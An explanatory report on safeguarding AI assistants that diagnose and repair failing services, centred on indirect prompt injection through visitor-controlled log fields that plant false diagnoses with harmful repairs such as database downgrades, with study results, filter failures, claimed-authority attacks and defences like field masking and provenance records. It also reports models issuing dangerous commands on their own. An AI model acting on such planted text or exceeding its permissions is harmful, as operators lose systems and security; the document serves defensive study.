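# Provenance, source separation, audit logs and authorisation for AI assistants that generate recovery actions

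## What is a recovery assistant, and what four safeguards does it need?

A recovery assistant is an AI system that helps operators restore a failed service or plant to normal. It reads data from the failing system, looks for a likely cause and proposes a repair. Some assistants also carry out the repair themselves. A recovery action is any repair of this kind, such as a return to an earlier software version (a rollback), a restart, or a new valve setting in a chemical plant.

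Most published work concerns cloud software, where the field is called AIOps (AI for IT operations). *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a mapping study of the research, lists several assistants in production use. One of them, XiHe, assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in twelve months and cut the time to find a root cause by 25.8%. All these production figures come from the operators that built the assistants, so they are better evidence of adoption than of benefit.

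A recovery assistant reads text that strangers can influence, and it may also have permission to change a live system. Four safeguards address this combination: provenance records, source separation, authorisation and an audit log.

### From alert to recovery

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a period when a service violates or credibly threatens an operational objective. The objective is usually numerical, such as completing 99.9% of payments within two seconds. The paper divides incident handling into six stages: detection, triage, localisation, diagnosis, mitigation and learning.

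The following case shows the stages in order. The fault follows an example from Zhao and colleagues, but the shop, the times and the attacker who appears later are invented. At 14:00 an online shop installs a new release of its checkout service. The release has a memory leak, meaning it keeps data it should discard. As memory fills, the program stalls more and more often to look for space to free. Payments slow down, and other services stop waiting for an answer and resend their requests, which adds load.

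Detection happens at 14:40, when the response time crosses its limit and a monitor raises an alert. Triage groups the alerts now arriving from the checkout, basket and database into one incident and gives it a severity and an owner. Localisation narrows the search to the checkout service, and diagnosis explains how the leak caused the slowdown. Mitigation is the repair, and learning turns the outcome into a new test, monitor or procedure.

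A restart would empty the memory and improve the graphs at once, but the leak would start again. A rollback removes the cause, though a success message from the deployment tool shows only that the command ran. Zhao and colleagues count the service as recovered only when it meets its objective again and the queues of waiting work have returned to an acceptable state.

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter on how the company's engineers handle failures, advises against starting with a search for the root cause in a major outage. It tells engineers to first get the system working as well as it can, by diverting traffic or switching off parts of it, and to preserve the logs for later. Recovery actions therefore often rest on an unproven diagnosis, and a safeguard that required certainty about the cause would be useless in practice.

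Responders rely on telemetry, change records and runbooks. Telemetry is the data that a running system produces about itself. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues) divides it into logs (records of single events), metrics (measurements over time) and traces (the path of one request through all the services it touches). In the checkout case, a metric shows memory climbing from 14:00, and the traces show requests spending their time in the checkout service. Change records list which versions and settings went live, and when. Google recommends recent changes as a place to start, since a working system tends to keep working until something acts on it. A runbook is an approved written procedure for a known kind of failure. Zhao and colleagues warn that a procedure that resolved an earlier incident may become unsafe after a change to the architecture or the storage.

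All of this evidence is imperfect. Many systems keep only a sample of their traces, clocks show different times, and a component affected by a fault can have worse symptoms than the one that contains it. In the checkout case, the repeated requests also hit the database, so its graphs look alarming and seem to support blaming the database.

### How a language model comes to act on a live system

A language model takes in and produces text, so to investigate an incident it needs software that turns some of its output into queries or commands and feeds the results back. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a test environment that assistants connect to through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of offering tools to models. Separate servers answer queries about metrics, logs and traces. Another server runs commands on Kubernetes, the software that starts, stops and places programs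 across a group of machines. An assistant can use this server to list or delete running programs.

Pasquini and colleagues describe the working cycle. An alert activates the assistant. It queries the telemetry over several rounds, choosing each query in the light of earlier results, and then submits a diagnosis and a remedy, either to a human operator or to another program that executes the remedy. Zhao and colleagues treat each step of the cycle as a choice, which can be written as follows:

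$$d_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid O_{0:t}, B_t, K_t, G_t, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{T})$$

The decision $d_t$ may be a query, a test, an action, a call for human help or a stop. The assistant's decision rule $\pi$ uses everything the assistant has observed so far ($O_{0:t}$), its current view of the possible causes ($B_t$), stored knowledge such as runbooks ($K_t$), a map of which services depend on which ($G_t$), its permissions ($\mathcal{P}$) and its tools ($\mathcal{T}$). The most important condition for safety is that any action it chooses must belong to $A_t^{\text{allowed}}$, the set of actions that the operator permits without a new human decision. More evidence can make the assistant more confident in its diagnosis, but it cannot add actions to that set.

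### Authority levels

An assistant's authority level is how far it may act on its own. Zhao and colleagues grade systems by the strongest action they take without a new human decision. Their scale starts with analytic software that only scores the data it receives, and only the four levels above it concern recovery assistants.

| Authority level | What the assistant may do | What stays with people | In the checkout case |
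|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Summarise, explain and recommend | Selecting the evidence, judging the advice, acting on it | Reads the incident ticket and recommends a rollback |
| Read-only investigator | Choose and run its own queries | Approving conclusions and making every change | Compares the memory graph with the release times |
| Supervised operator | Prepare a bounded action, and execute it after explicit approval | Authorising the action | Prepares the rollback and waits for an engineer |
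| Bounded automatic operator | Execute reversible actions that people have approved in advance | Setting the limits, reviewing exceptions, holding a kill switch | Rolls back the checkout release unasked, but cannot touch the database |

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) defines an assistant's level by the tools it may read with, the tools it may write with, and the gates it cannot bypass. The level therefore depends on the permissions around the model, and a stronger model does not raise it. The same model can be an adviser on the database and a supervised operator on the checkout service. Few published systems have reached the higher levels. Of the 22 that Zhao and colleagues audited, only two exercised write authority.

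Even the lower levels can cause harm. An adviser changes nothing itself, but a tired engineer may do what it recommends. For this reason, Pasquini and colleagues designed their malicious remedies to resemble common, valid fixes.

### When the repair does more damage than the fault

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes a recovery action that made things worse, with no AI involved. Knight, a stockbroker, had put new trading code on seven of its eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. That server still held an old, defective routine, and the new code reused the flag that had once activated it. On 1 August 2012, orders with the flag reached the eighth server, which began sending out further orders without stopping. While looking for the source, Knight's staff removed the new code from the other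 seven servers, and incoming orders then set off the old routine there too. In about 45 minutes Knight traded more than 397 million shares, and it eventually lost over $460 million. The SEC found that removing the code worsened the problem but did not estimate by how much.

Knight's mistaken repair was a rollback, the same type of action that is right for the checkout service. Whether a rollback is safe depends on what it leaves running. Waiting was also harmful, because Knight's system stayed connected to the market throughout. The SEC faulted the firm for lacking clear guidance on when to disconnect it. A safeguard that blocked or delayed every action would also do harm.

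Assistants also choose badly when no attacker is involved. Clark and colleagues tested several combinations of assistant and model on 90 failures and checked whether the service had recovered. The best combination repaired 78.5% of the failures and the worst 40.4%. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may do better, and a failed repair in a test is not necessarily harmful.

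### An outsider's text in the log

In the checkout case, the service's error log also contains a field that copies text from visitors' requests. Somebody outside the company has used that field to plant a message that blames the slowdown on the database version and recommends a downgrade. The downgrade would not stop the memory leak. It would interrupt the database, might leave recent data unreadable and would bring back security flaws that later versions had fixed.

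This is prompt injection, in which somebody places text in material that a model reads so that the model obeys it as an instruction or draws a false conclusion from it. In direct injection, the attacker writes to the model itself. In indirect injection, the text arrives through something the model consults, such as a web page, a database or, here, a log. The planted message can offer a plausible diagnosis without containing any command. An assistant that is still trying to repair the checkout may then pick the downgrade as the best repair, as Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated with manipulated telemetry.

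### The four safeguards

A provenance record is data that travels with a piece of evidence and lists its source, its time, the steps it has passed through and the parties who could have altered it. For the planted message, the record would show that it came from a visitor's request at 14:43 and passed through the log collector and then the search tool. It would also list anyone on the internet as a possible writer.

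Source separation sorts content by who could have written it and prevents untrusted content from controlling what a privileged system does. A source is trusted if only authorised people or systems can write to it, and untrusted if an outsider can put text or values into it. A single log entry can contain both kinds of content, as when the shop's own software writes the memory reading and a visitor supplies the field next to it. Trusted content can still be wrong, for example when a runbook is outdated.

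Authorisation establishes who allowed the action. Under role-based authorisation, the operator grants permissions to defined roles, such as on-call engineer or database administrator. Separation of duties prevents any one party from both proposing and approving a sensitive action. A policy gate can enforce both. It is software outside the model that allows or refuses each proposed action by fixed rules. The shop's gate might allow a rollback of today's checkout release with one engineer's approval, but refuse any change of database version without a database administrator's approval.

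Showing all this afterwards requires an audit log, a protected record of what the assistant received and proposed, who approved the proposal and what happened next. The log should be tamper-evident, so that others can detect later changes or deletions even if they could not prevent them.

Bilal and colleagues combine similar elements in an "operational assurance contract", which specifies the permitted tools, required evidence, independent gates, rollback duties and audit requirements for each authority level. They present it as their own synthesis, not as tested practice. In the checkout case, removing any one of the elements allows the damage to happen, which is a reason to use them together.

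Suppose the shop has every safeguard except provenance records. A log tool condenses ten thousand error lines into a short summary, which mentions a conflict with the database version that an outsider had described. The separation rule treats the summary as trusted because it comes from the shop's own tool, and no record shows that the claim came from an outsider.

If the assistant records provenance but doesn't separate sources, the message is labelled accurately, but the label has no effect. The model reads the message along with everything else and ranks the downgrade first. The gate sends the proposal to a database administrator, who sees a fluent explanation, alarming database graphs and a checkout that has been failing for half an hour. She is likely to accept the fluent but uncertain diagnosis, which Zhao and colleagues list as a failure mode called automation bias. How well her approval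 protects the shop depends on the evidence she sees.

If authorisation is missing but the other three safeguards work perfectly, the planted message never reaches the decision. However, the assistant finds a two-year-old runbook in which the shop's own staff recommended the same downgrade for a similar slowdown, and a runbook is a trusted source. If the assistant has an administrator's credentials and no authorisation check blocks the action, it downgrades the database even without an attacker's influence.

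Without an audit log, the shop cannot establish after the downgrade whether the idea came from the visitor's field, the runbook or the model's own error, so it does not know what to fix, and the field stays open. The mistaken diagnosis may also enter the store of past incidents that the assistant consults, where it would serve as a precedent for downgrading the database the next time the checkout slows down. Zhao and colleagues warn that a wrong diagnosis can support a later one in this way.

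## How can an outsider's text change a recovery action?

A web server records much of what its visitors send. When somebody requests a page that doesn't exist, the log usually keeps the requested address and the name and version that the browser reports. After a failed login, the log often keeps the attempted username. Engineers want these details because an error is hard to investigate without the input that caused it. But the visitor chooses all of them, and can enter any text as a username. Apache, which publishes a widely used web server, warns in its documentation that log files may contain information that comes directly from the client "without escaping", meaning that the server doesn't neutralise special characters first.

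Cloud platforms have the same exposure. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) point out that providers record the names of stored files, request parameters and browser identifiers exactly as they arrive. This is the right practice because investigators need a faithful log. But if a program copies the log into a model's input, the model may mistake a visitor's words for the operator's instructions, since both are plain text.

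An outsider can write a sentence into a username field but not into the network address the server records for him. He can't set a metric directly, but he can raise the error count by sending requests that fail.

In December 2024 the security company Tenable told Google that text in a browser identifier could reach Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for cloud operations, through the logs. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) explains that the assistant processed the planted text when a user asked about the logs, and could then show the user a deceptive link. Google's fix, in place by March 2025, was to stop displaying clickable links in log summaries. This removes one harmful result, but the outsider's text can still reach the model.

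### A false diagnosis that brings its own repair

Pasquini and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) test whether an outsider's text can change the repair itself. Their attacker has no account or inside knowledge, and can only use the public interface, as any visitor can. He doesn't know which model the assistant uses or whether a person approves its proposals. The attack requires a service with a recovery assistant, a public interface, and at least one piece of telemetry that includes something a visitor sent. Most online services with a recovery assistant probably meet the other two conditions.

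As in the checkout case, the planted text contains a false diagnosis and a matching repair that leaves the system open to a later attack. The assistant is looking for a cause and a remedy, and it can take both from the text with almost no effort. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking, after the tendency of AI systems to meet an objective in easy ways that their designers did not intend.

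The researchers ran the attack on three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They tested each application with two assistant designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker had one of three goals: to downgrade software to a vulnerable version, install software from a malicious source, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials. An attack succeeded if the assistant's repair matched the one the attacker wanted. The researchers used o4-mini to judge the matches and found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

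The attack succeeded in 90% of trials overall, 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. The downgrade, which is also the attacker's goal in the checkout case, succeeded most often, at 93%, compared with 88% for each of the other two goals. Pasquini and colleagues think this is because it looks most like an ordinary repair. The success rate was lowest against the booking service, at 82%, because an outsider could only get text into the web addresses in its traces, and the encoding of special characters garbled the message. This lower rate still offers little protection, because an attacker can try repeatedly.

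In one respect, the tests were easier for the attacker than the checkout case would be, because the applications had no defect of their own. The attacker's failing requests had caused the errors that raised the alert, so there was no evidence of a real defect to contradict his explanation. The checkout service does have a defect, and its memory graph and release time point to it. It is an open question whether an assistant would give that evidence more weight than the planted message, and the answer can't be inferred from the 90% figure.

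The alert itself made less difference. When Pasquini and colleagues had the assistant that had best resisted the attack inspect the systems on a schedule, without any alert, the attack still worked in 11 of 15 runs.

### Why injection filters miss it

A filter, meaning a separate program that scans a model's input for prompt injection, may not catch the text. Pasquini and colleagues tested three filters on every line that the assistant read. Microsoft's commercial Prompt Shields and Meta's freely available Prompt Guard 2 missed every planted message, and DataSentinel, a research system, missed 85%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean input, which suggests that they detect something quite specific that these messages lack.

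Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, found much the same with 32 planted texts in cloud logs. Microsoft's filter and an open-source filter each caught one, and Google's caught none. The open-source filter also raised a false alarm on a harmless log. Amazon's filter does not inspect what a model's tools return, so it did not check the logs. The filters that do inspect such content recognised the same texts once Shah removed the log formatting. He attributes the misses to developers training filters on blunt commands to disregard instructions, and to timestamps, severity levels and service names making the planted text look like routine operations.

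AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells a recovery assistant called DevOps Agent. According to its security documentation, the assistant uses classifiers to detect prompt injection, and its tools cannot change any resource, except to open tickets and support cases. An injected downgrade could appear in the assistant's findings, but the assistant could not carry it out. AWS also makes customers responsible for connecting only data sources that they trust. Customers can't meet that condition just by choosing sources carefully if a log records strangers' requests, because somebody also has to treat the fields within that log differently from one another.

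### Masking the outsider's text

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, removes all visitors' words from an application's logs and does not try to decide which are malicious. It relies on the observation that an application produces a limited number of kinds of log entry, most with a fixed structure, and that a diagnosis rarely depends on what a visitor typed.

The setup takes place before the assistant goes into service:

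1. A program explores the application and lists every place where it accepts input. Engineers add any that the program missed.
2. The program sends a harmless marker word through all of these inputs, including requests that cause errors.
3. It then searches all logs, metrics and traces for the marker. Wherever the marker turns up, an outsider's text could turn up too.
4. For each kind of entry it finds, a language model writes a template that separates the fixed wording from the variable fields. The program tests the template on entries with random characters in place of the marker and sends it back for correction if it fails. For strictly structured data, ordinary software derives the template.
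5. The fields that held the marker receive the label "untrusted".

Once the assistant is running, AIOpsShield filters the telemetry before the assistant reads it. It compares each entry with the templates and replaces every untrusted value with a neutral name, such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same name, so the assistant can still tell that one user appears in fifty errors. In the checkout case, the assistant would read the time, the error code and the memory figure as before, but a placeholder would replace the visitor's recommendation to downgrade. The original log remains intact for engineers.

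The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the shop and 12 for the booking service. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded. To check for side effects, they gave an assistant 12 tasks involving ordinary faults, three times each, with no attacker present. It solved 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on controls for AI systems that work through long tasks, concludes that the defence did not hurt normal performance. The result supports this, but 36 runs could not reveal a modest loss. All 12 tasks also came from two kinds of fault, a missing database user and a wrongly configured network port, and neither depends on what a visitor typed.

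Some faults depend on the text a customer enters. Suppose the checkout crashes whenever a customer's surname contains an unusual character. If placeholders replace customers' text in the assistant's copy of the log, the assistant would see that certain placeholders recur in the crashes, but not the character itself. An engineer would have to open the original log to find it.

The protection also depends on the setup having found every path. If a new release adds a log entry that copies a visitor's text, no template covers it until somebody runs the setup again. Some entries have too little structure for a template. Pasquini and colleagues cannot guarantee the generated templates for every input, so they recommend that people check them. The defence doesn't cover false information that arrives by another route, such as a malicious tool. The attacker in their tests also did not know about AIOpsShield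 and did not try to get around it. The result of zero therefore shows that the masking works where it applies, but it is little evidence of how hard a gap would be to find.

### Tags, keyword scrubbing and fixed answers

Many operators will first try something simpler, such as telling the model which text to distrust. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how well this works. They studied a GPT-4o-mini assistant for security analysts, who look for intrusions in logs. The assistant classified log entries as harmless or malicious, summarised them and recommended remedies. For each of these three tasks, they tested four types of planted text against four levels of defence, which made 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious logs and 80 harmless ones. The logs were artificial but modelled on public datasets.

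At the lowest level, there is no defence, and the program pastes the log fields straight into the model's input. At the second, the program wraps each field in tags and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. At the third, a scrubber also replaces phrases typical of injection. At the fourth, the program keeps the tags but drops the scrubber, and forces the answer into a fixed form. The model can only choose remedies from three prepared sentences.

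Across all tasks, the planted text succeeded in 26.6% of cases without a defence, and in 17.3%, 13.2% and 11.8% at the three higher defence levels. Summarisation was the most vulnerable task and raises these averages. Without a defence, text that imitated the log's own structure spoiled 96% of summaries, usually by making the model omit the attack or play it down.

The remediation results are closest to the work of a recovery assistant. "Success" here means that the model recommended no action, or argued against escalation, although the log showed a real attack. The table gives these results as percentages of the malicious logs.

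| Defence | Crude command | Claimed authority | Imitated log structure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 34 | 39 | 21 |
| Tags | 4 | 11 | 37 | 13 |
| Tags and scrubber | 8 | 21 | 8 | 9 |
| Tags and fixed answers | 1 | 20 | 10 | 8 |

The averages include a fourth type, commands that pose as encoded text, which never worked in this task. With 120 logs per condition, Pandey and Bhujang estimate an uncertainty of about seven to nine percentage points, so small differences between rows mean little. The fall from 37% to 8% for imitated structure is much larger than that uncertainty. For claimed authority, there is no sign that the scrubber or the fixed answers improved on tags alone, and one attempt in five still succeeded against the strongest defence overall.

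In a claimed-authority attack, the attacker writes the planted text as if it came from someone with standing, such as a security administrator who has already cleared the entry. The contrast with crude commands was sharper in the classification task, where commands to ignore earlier instructions never worked, but claimed authority made the undefended model label 68% of malicious logs harmless. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that safety training makes models resist the familiar wording of crude commands, which a false claim of authority does not contain. On their account, the model still detects the signs of an attack but gives them less weight because somebody responsible seems to have vouched for the entry. This would also explain why fixed answers help so little against claimed authority, since the model has read the claim before it chooses an answer. The explanation remains a hypothesis because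 the experiment recorded only the model's answers.

Pasquini and colleagues saw the same contrast when they replaced their false diagnoses with ten stock injection phrases in the setting that had been easiest to attack. None of the phrases succeeded, and in about half of these runs the assistant identified the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures. A command to drop the task stands out in a log, where an assistant would normally find diagnoses or notes from colleagues. An operator who tests an assistant only with crude commands will therefore overestimate its safety.

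Manivannan and Alharthi propose going further than tags by separating the fields that the cloud provider generates from those that a client supplies, and by limiting the length of the client's fields before they reach the model. They would also bar the software that links events from using the client's raw text. Their prototype applies only this last rule. The client's text still reaches the model, which may treat it as true. Integrity labels enforced outside the model, or a second model that handles the untrusted text alone, would address this weakness more directly.

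### Do newer models resist?

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini are old models, and such results become outdated quickly. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator from earlier findings on prompt injection. It predicted that crude commands would succeed against an undefended classifier 92% of the time, but the actual rate was zero.

Shah tested eight models in April 2026, some of them much newer. Each could read cloud logs and issue commands, which the test software intercepted before they ran. Shah planted 32 texts containing harmful commands, many presented as the documented fix for an error. Each model faced every text five times, for a total of 160 attacks. Shah also gave each model ten harmless logs, five times each, to measure how often it issued a dangerous command without an attacker.

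| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
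| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The choice of model matters, and the two Claude models did far better than GPT-4o. But the zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 means only that it never copied the planted command word for word. In 31 of the 160 trials it issued a dangerous command of its own, which it never did on the harmless logs. A false diagnosis also leads the assistant to write the harmful repair itself, so the second column is the better guide to that kind of attack. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often without an attacker as with one, so its 15.6% may reflect a general readiness to make changes.

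Detecting the attack did not always prevent dangerous commands. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged the injection in 128 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 115, the two highest counts of any model, but both still issued dangerous commands in some trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a planted command as suspicious, removed the most obviously malicious part and issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

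Instructing the models to investigate and report, but not make any changes, had a large effect. Llama 3.3 70B still issued the planted command in 30% of trials, but no other model did so in more than 2%. Because the instruction is only more text for the model to process, Shah recommends giving tools that make changes only to assistants that need them, and having separate software check every proposed command.

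Shah worked alone, wrote the planted texts himself and identified dangerous commands using simple text patterns that nobody has validated. He did not test any assistant in production use. His ranking of models is therefore provisional, and it doesn't include models released after April 2026. Nobody has repeated Pasquini and colleagues' experiment, which used tailored false diagnoses, on the models in Shah's table.

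### Would a human approver notice?

People often cite human approval as a safeguard, and an experienced engineer would probably refuse to downgrade a database if she knew that a stranger had suggested it. None of these studies tested human reviewers, so we don't know how often they would catch a false diagnosis, but there is some evidence about what they would see.

In the trials of Pasquini and colleagues, the assistants often made the attacker's story more convincing. One looked up the exact version of the web server, which the planted text had not mentioned, and added it to the explanation. The version was not publicly available. A reviewer who checked it would have found it correct, and would have had more reason to believe the false conclusion beside it.

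The interface may also hide the source. In the Gemini case, users saw the planted text only if they clicked to open further details. An assistant's report can leave out much of the evidence behind it. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had eleven models investigate simulated intrusions and cite the log records that supported their findings. On average, the models retrieved sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the attack steps that could be proved from the logs, but the records they cited supported only 25.0%. These logs contained no planted false text, yet a reviewer who followed every citation could have confirmed little more than half of the steps for which the models had retrieved sufficient evidence.

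The original log entry is much easier to judge than the assistant's account of it. Pasquini and colleagues observe that advice on how to fix a fault does not legitimately belong in a log, and their planted entries looked broken. In the checkout case, the database administrator might find the assistant's statement that "error logs indicate a conflict with the database version" reasonable. If the screen showed the entry itself, with a note that a visitor had typed the relevant field at 14:43, she would have good grounds to refuse the recovery action. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the interface keep the origin of each field visible, and that the model name the fields behind any judgement that a log is harmless.

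Under any approval rules, the administrator can also check some facts without the assistant. The change records, which visitors to the shop's website cannot write to, show that the database version is the same as yesterday's and that only the checkout has a new release.

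## What must be recorded about where evidence came from?

The database administrator can refuse the downgrade if she knows that a visitor typed the advice and that no visitor can write to the change records. Neither fact is visible in the advice, so the shop's software has to note them when it collects the evidence and keep the notes attached until somebody decides on the recovery action.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, publishes a general model of provenance called *PROV-DM* (2013). It defines provenance as a record of who and what helped to make, shape or pass on a thing, such as a piece of data. In this model, an entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a log entry or a page of a manual. An activity, such as a log search, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program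 that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

Relations connect these types. An activity uses one entity and generates another, and the new entity may derive from the old one. Attribution links an entity to the agent responsible for it, and association does the same for an activity. Under delegation, one agent acts on behalf of a second agent, and the second keeps some responsibility for the outcome. If a shop lets an assistant act for it, the record therefore still shows the shop as a responsible party.

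W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) illustrates the model with a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart. She follows the record from the chart to a table of regional totals, then to the government dataset behind it, and finds the name of the person who carried out both steps. The planted message in the checkout case has a similar path:

1. A visitor sends a request that contains the advice, and the web server's logging generates an error entry.
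2. The log collector uses the entry and generates a copy in the log store.
3. The search tool uses the copy and generates a list of results.
4. The assistant uses the results, along with memory readings and a runbook, and generates a diagnosis.
5. The assistant uses the diagnosis and generates a proposed recovery action.

The runbook joins this path at the fourth step, but its own history begins with the employee who wrote it and the colleague who approved it. W3C treats each version of a document as a separate entity, linked to the document in general, so the record can identify the version the assistant read even if somebody edits the runbook later. W3C calls a procedure that an agent follows during an activity a "plan", which lets the record distinguish a runbook that the assistant followed from one that it only read.

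### Reading a text and relying on it

The fact that a process used an entity does not prove that its output was derived from that entity. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a colour that never reaches the canvas, so the painting is not derived from that paint. The standard does not specify how to establish that derivation took place.

It is difficult to tell which evidence a language model used, because the whole input passes through the same computation and the output doesn't show which sentence shaped it. The assistant may read the planted advice and still base its diagnosis on the memory graph, or it may adopt the advice and cite only the graph. A record should therefore list everything the assistant read, which the surrounding software can log exactly, and separately list the evidence the assistant cites, which is only the assistant's account of its reasons.

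According to the documentation of prov, a software library for the W3C provenance model, provenance captures somebody's account of what happened, and two conflicting accounts can both be valid records. Having the logging and search software write the record is therefore safer than asking the AI model where its information came from.

### The fields of a provenance record

Bilal and colleagues want the software that retrieves evidence to record the evidence's source, period of validity and trust level, and whether newer evidence exists. They also want a pointer to the exact place in the source, such as a query number or a row. The table below combines these with other fields that the checkout case requires.

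| Field | Reason for recording it | Example: a memory reading |
|---|---|---|
| Source and exact location | A reviewer can open the original | Metrics store, saved query 311 |
| Possible writers | Shows whether an outsider could have chosen the content | The shop's monitoring program |
| Event time | Puts the evidence in order with other events | 14:45 |
| Collection time | Shows what the assistant could have known when it decided | 14:46 |
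| Period of validity | Stops an old reading or procedure from passing as current | Five minutes |
| Version | Identifies the text or software release concerned | Checkout release 8.2 |
| Content hash | Shows whether the stored content is still what the assistant read | Hash of the query result |
| Transformations | Shows where a filter, sample or summary may have changed or lost something | Averaged over each minute |
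| Newer evidence | Warns that a later reading or revision may overturn this one | None at 14:48 |

A content hash is a short value that a program computes from the content. Changing even one character will in practice produce a different value. A matching hash does not identify who wrote the content. An intruder who can replace both the content and the hash can hide a change, so the stored record needs its own protection.

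Each field of a log entry needs its own list of possible writers. The system must keep these lists through every transformation, because anyone who could write to an entry could have influenced a summary made from it.

Evidence records also need more than one timestamp. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four times: when the event happened, when somebody created the record of it, when the person or program checking the evidence first received that record, and the cutoff for the assessment. Suppose a developer writes a warning about the rollback at 14:30, the assistant proposes the rollback at 14:48, and the assistant's search index receives the warning only at 15:05. An investigator who sees only the creation time would conclude that the assistant ignored the warning. The time of receipt shows that the assistant could not have read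 the warning before proposing the rollback. The paper uses only constructed cases, so it shows that the distinction is coherent but not that it improves investigations.

Medicine has a similar problem, because a recommendation may rest on a guideline that has since changed. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose to label each medical source with its authors, date, type and strength of evidence, and to record the exact section and version used. They would also log every update to the collection of sources, so that an auditor can see what it contained when the system made a recommendation. The paper presents a design but no prototype.

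The period of validity is the hardest field to fill in. A memory reading loses its value within minutes, whereas a runbook may stay correct for years and then become wrong as soon as somebody changes the system it describes. Bilal and colleagues give the example of a runbook that goes stale after a change in logging, and warn that stale instructions can be worse than none when they guide a change. An expiry date alone would miss such cases, so it would be better to tie the runbook's validity to the versions it covers. The shop's two-year-old advice to downgrade the database would then lapse when a newer database version was installed, even if somebody had opened the page recently.

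### What an assistant may do with each class of source

Bilal and colleagues divide operational sources into three classes. Authoritative sources include policies that software enforces, approved configurations, verified network maps and the register of equipment and its owners. Consultative sources include manuals, tickets and reviews of past incidents. Untrusted sources include chat logs, documents from outside the organisation and log text that users can influence.

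When considering a change, an assistant should prefer recent, authoritative sources. It may use a consultative source as a lead, but must confirm the lead against independent evidence from the system before proposing a change. An untrusted source may suggest a hypothesis, but the assistant must not base any change on it without independent checks. In the checkout case, the assistant may respond to the visitor's message by checking whether the database version has changed. If the change records show that it has not, the assistant makes no further use of the message.

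Authoritative sources can also be wrong about the live system. An approved configuration records what the operator intended, but the machines may no longer match it. At Knight Capital, a list of intended releases would not have shown that the eighth server still ran the old code, and only a check of the server itself could have revealed it.

Consultative sources usually count as trusted, but they rank lower because their content is more likely to be outdated or incomplete. Bilal and colleagues list tickets as consultative in one part of their survey and as untrusted in another. Both can be correct, since some companies let customers open tickets and others allow only staff to do so. An operator should therefore classify each source by recording who can write to it, rather than giving every document of the same type the same class. The survey contains no experiment on whether these classes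 lead to better repairs.

### A record for the checkout rollback

At 14:48 the assistant proposes to return the checkout service to release 8.1. The record of this proposal should separate the observations the assistant took from a source, the inferences it drew from them, and the proposal itself. Otherwise a reader could take the inference "release 8.2 leaks memory" to be as certain as the measurement "memory rose to 7 GB".

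The assistant collected all the observations in the following table between 14:46 and 14:47. The software stored a hash of each result and found no newer evidence at 14:48.

| Label | Observation | Source | Event time | Transformations | Possible writers | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | Checkout memory rose steadily from 2 GB to 7 GB | Metrics store, query 311 | 14:00–14:45 | Averaged per minute | Monitoring program | 14:51 |
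| O2 | Requests were level until 14:35, then doubled; database load rose from 14:36 | Metrics store, query 312 | 14:00–14:45 | Counted per minute | Monitoring program; visitors can raise the count | 14:51 |
| O3 | Slow requests spent most of their time in the checkout service | Trace store, query 87 | 14:30–14:45 | One request in 100 kept | The shop's services; visitors choose the web addresses | 14:51 |
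| O4 | Release 8.2 replaced 8.1 on all twelve checkout servers | Version report from each server | 14:00 | None | Deployment system | Next deployment |
| O5 | Nobody changed the database version | Change records for all database servers, complete list | Yesterday 14:00 to today 14:47 | Filtered by server | Database administrators | Next change |
| O6 | Release 8.2 left the format of stored orders unchanged | Release record for 8.2 | 13:10 | None | Checkout developers | Next release |
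| O7 | The runbook allows a rollback if the format of stored orders is unchanged | Rollback runbook, version 7 | Reviewed last month | None | Operations staff | Next change to the deployment system |
| O8 | An error entry advises a database downgrade | Error log, visitor's field | 14:43 | Copied by log collector and search tool | Anyone on the internet | Usable only as a lead |

The inferences and the proposal then refer to these observations by label.

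| Type | Statement | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Release 8.2 leaks memory | O1, O2, O3, O4 | Nobody has reproduced the leak |
| Inference | Repeated requests caused the database load | O2, O5 | The traces cover only a sample of requests |
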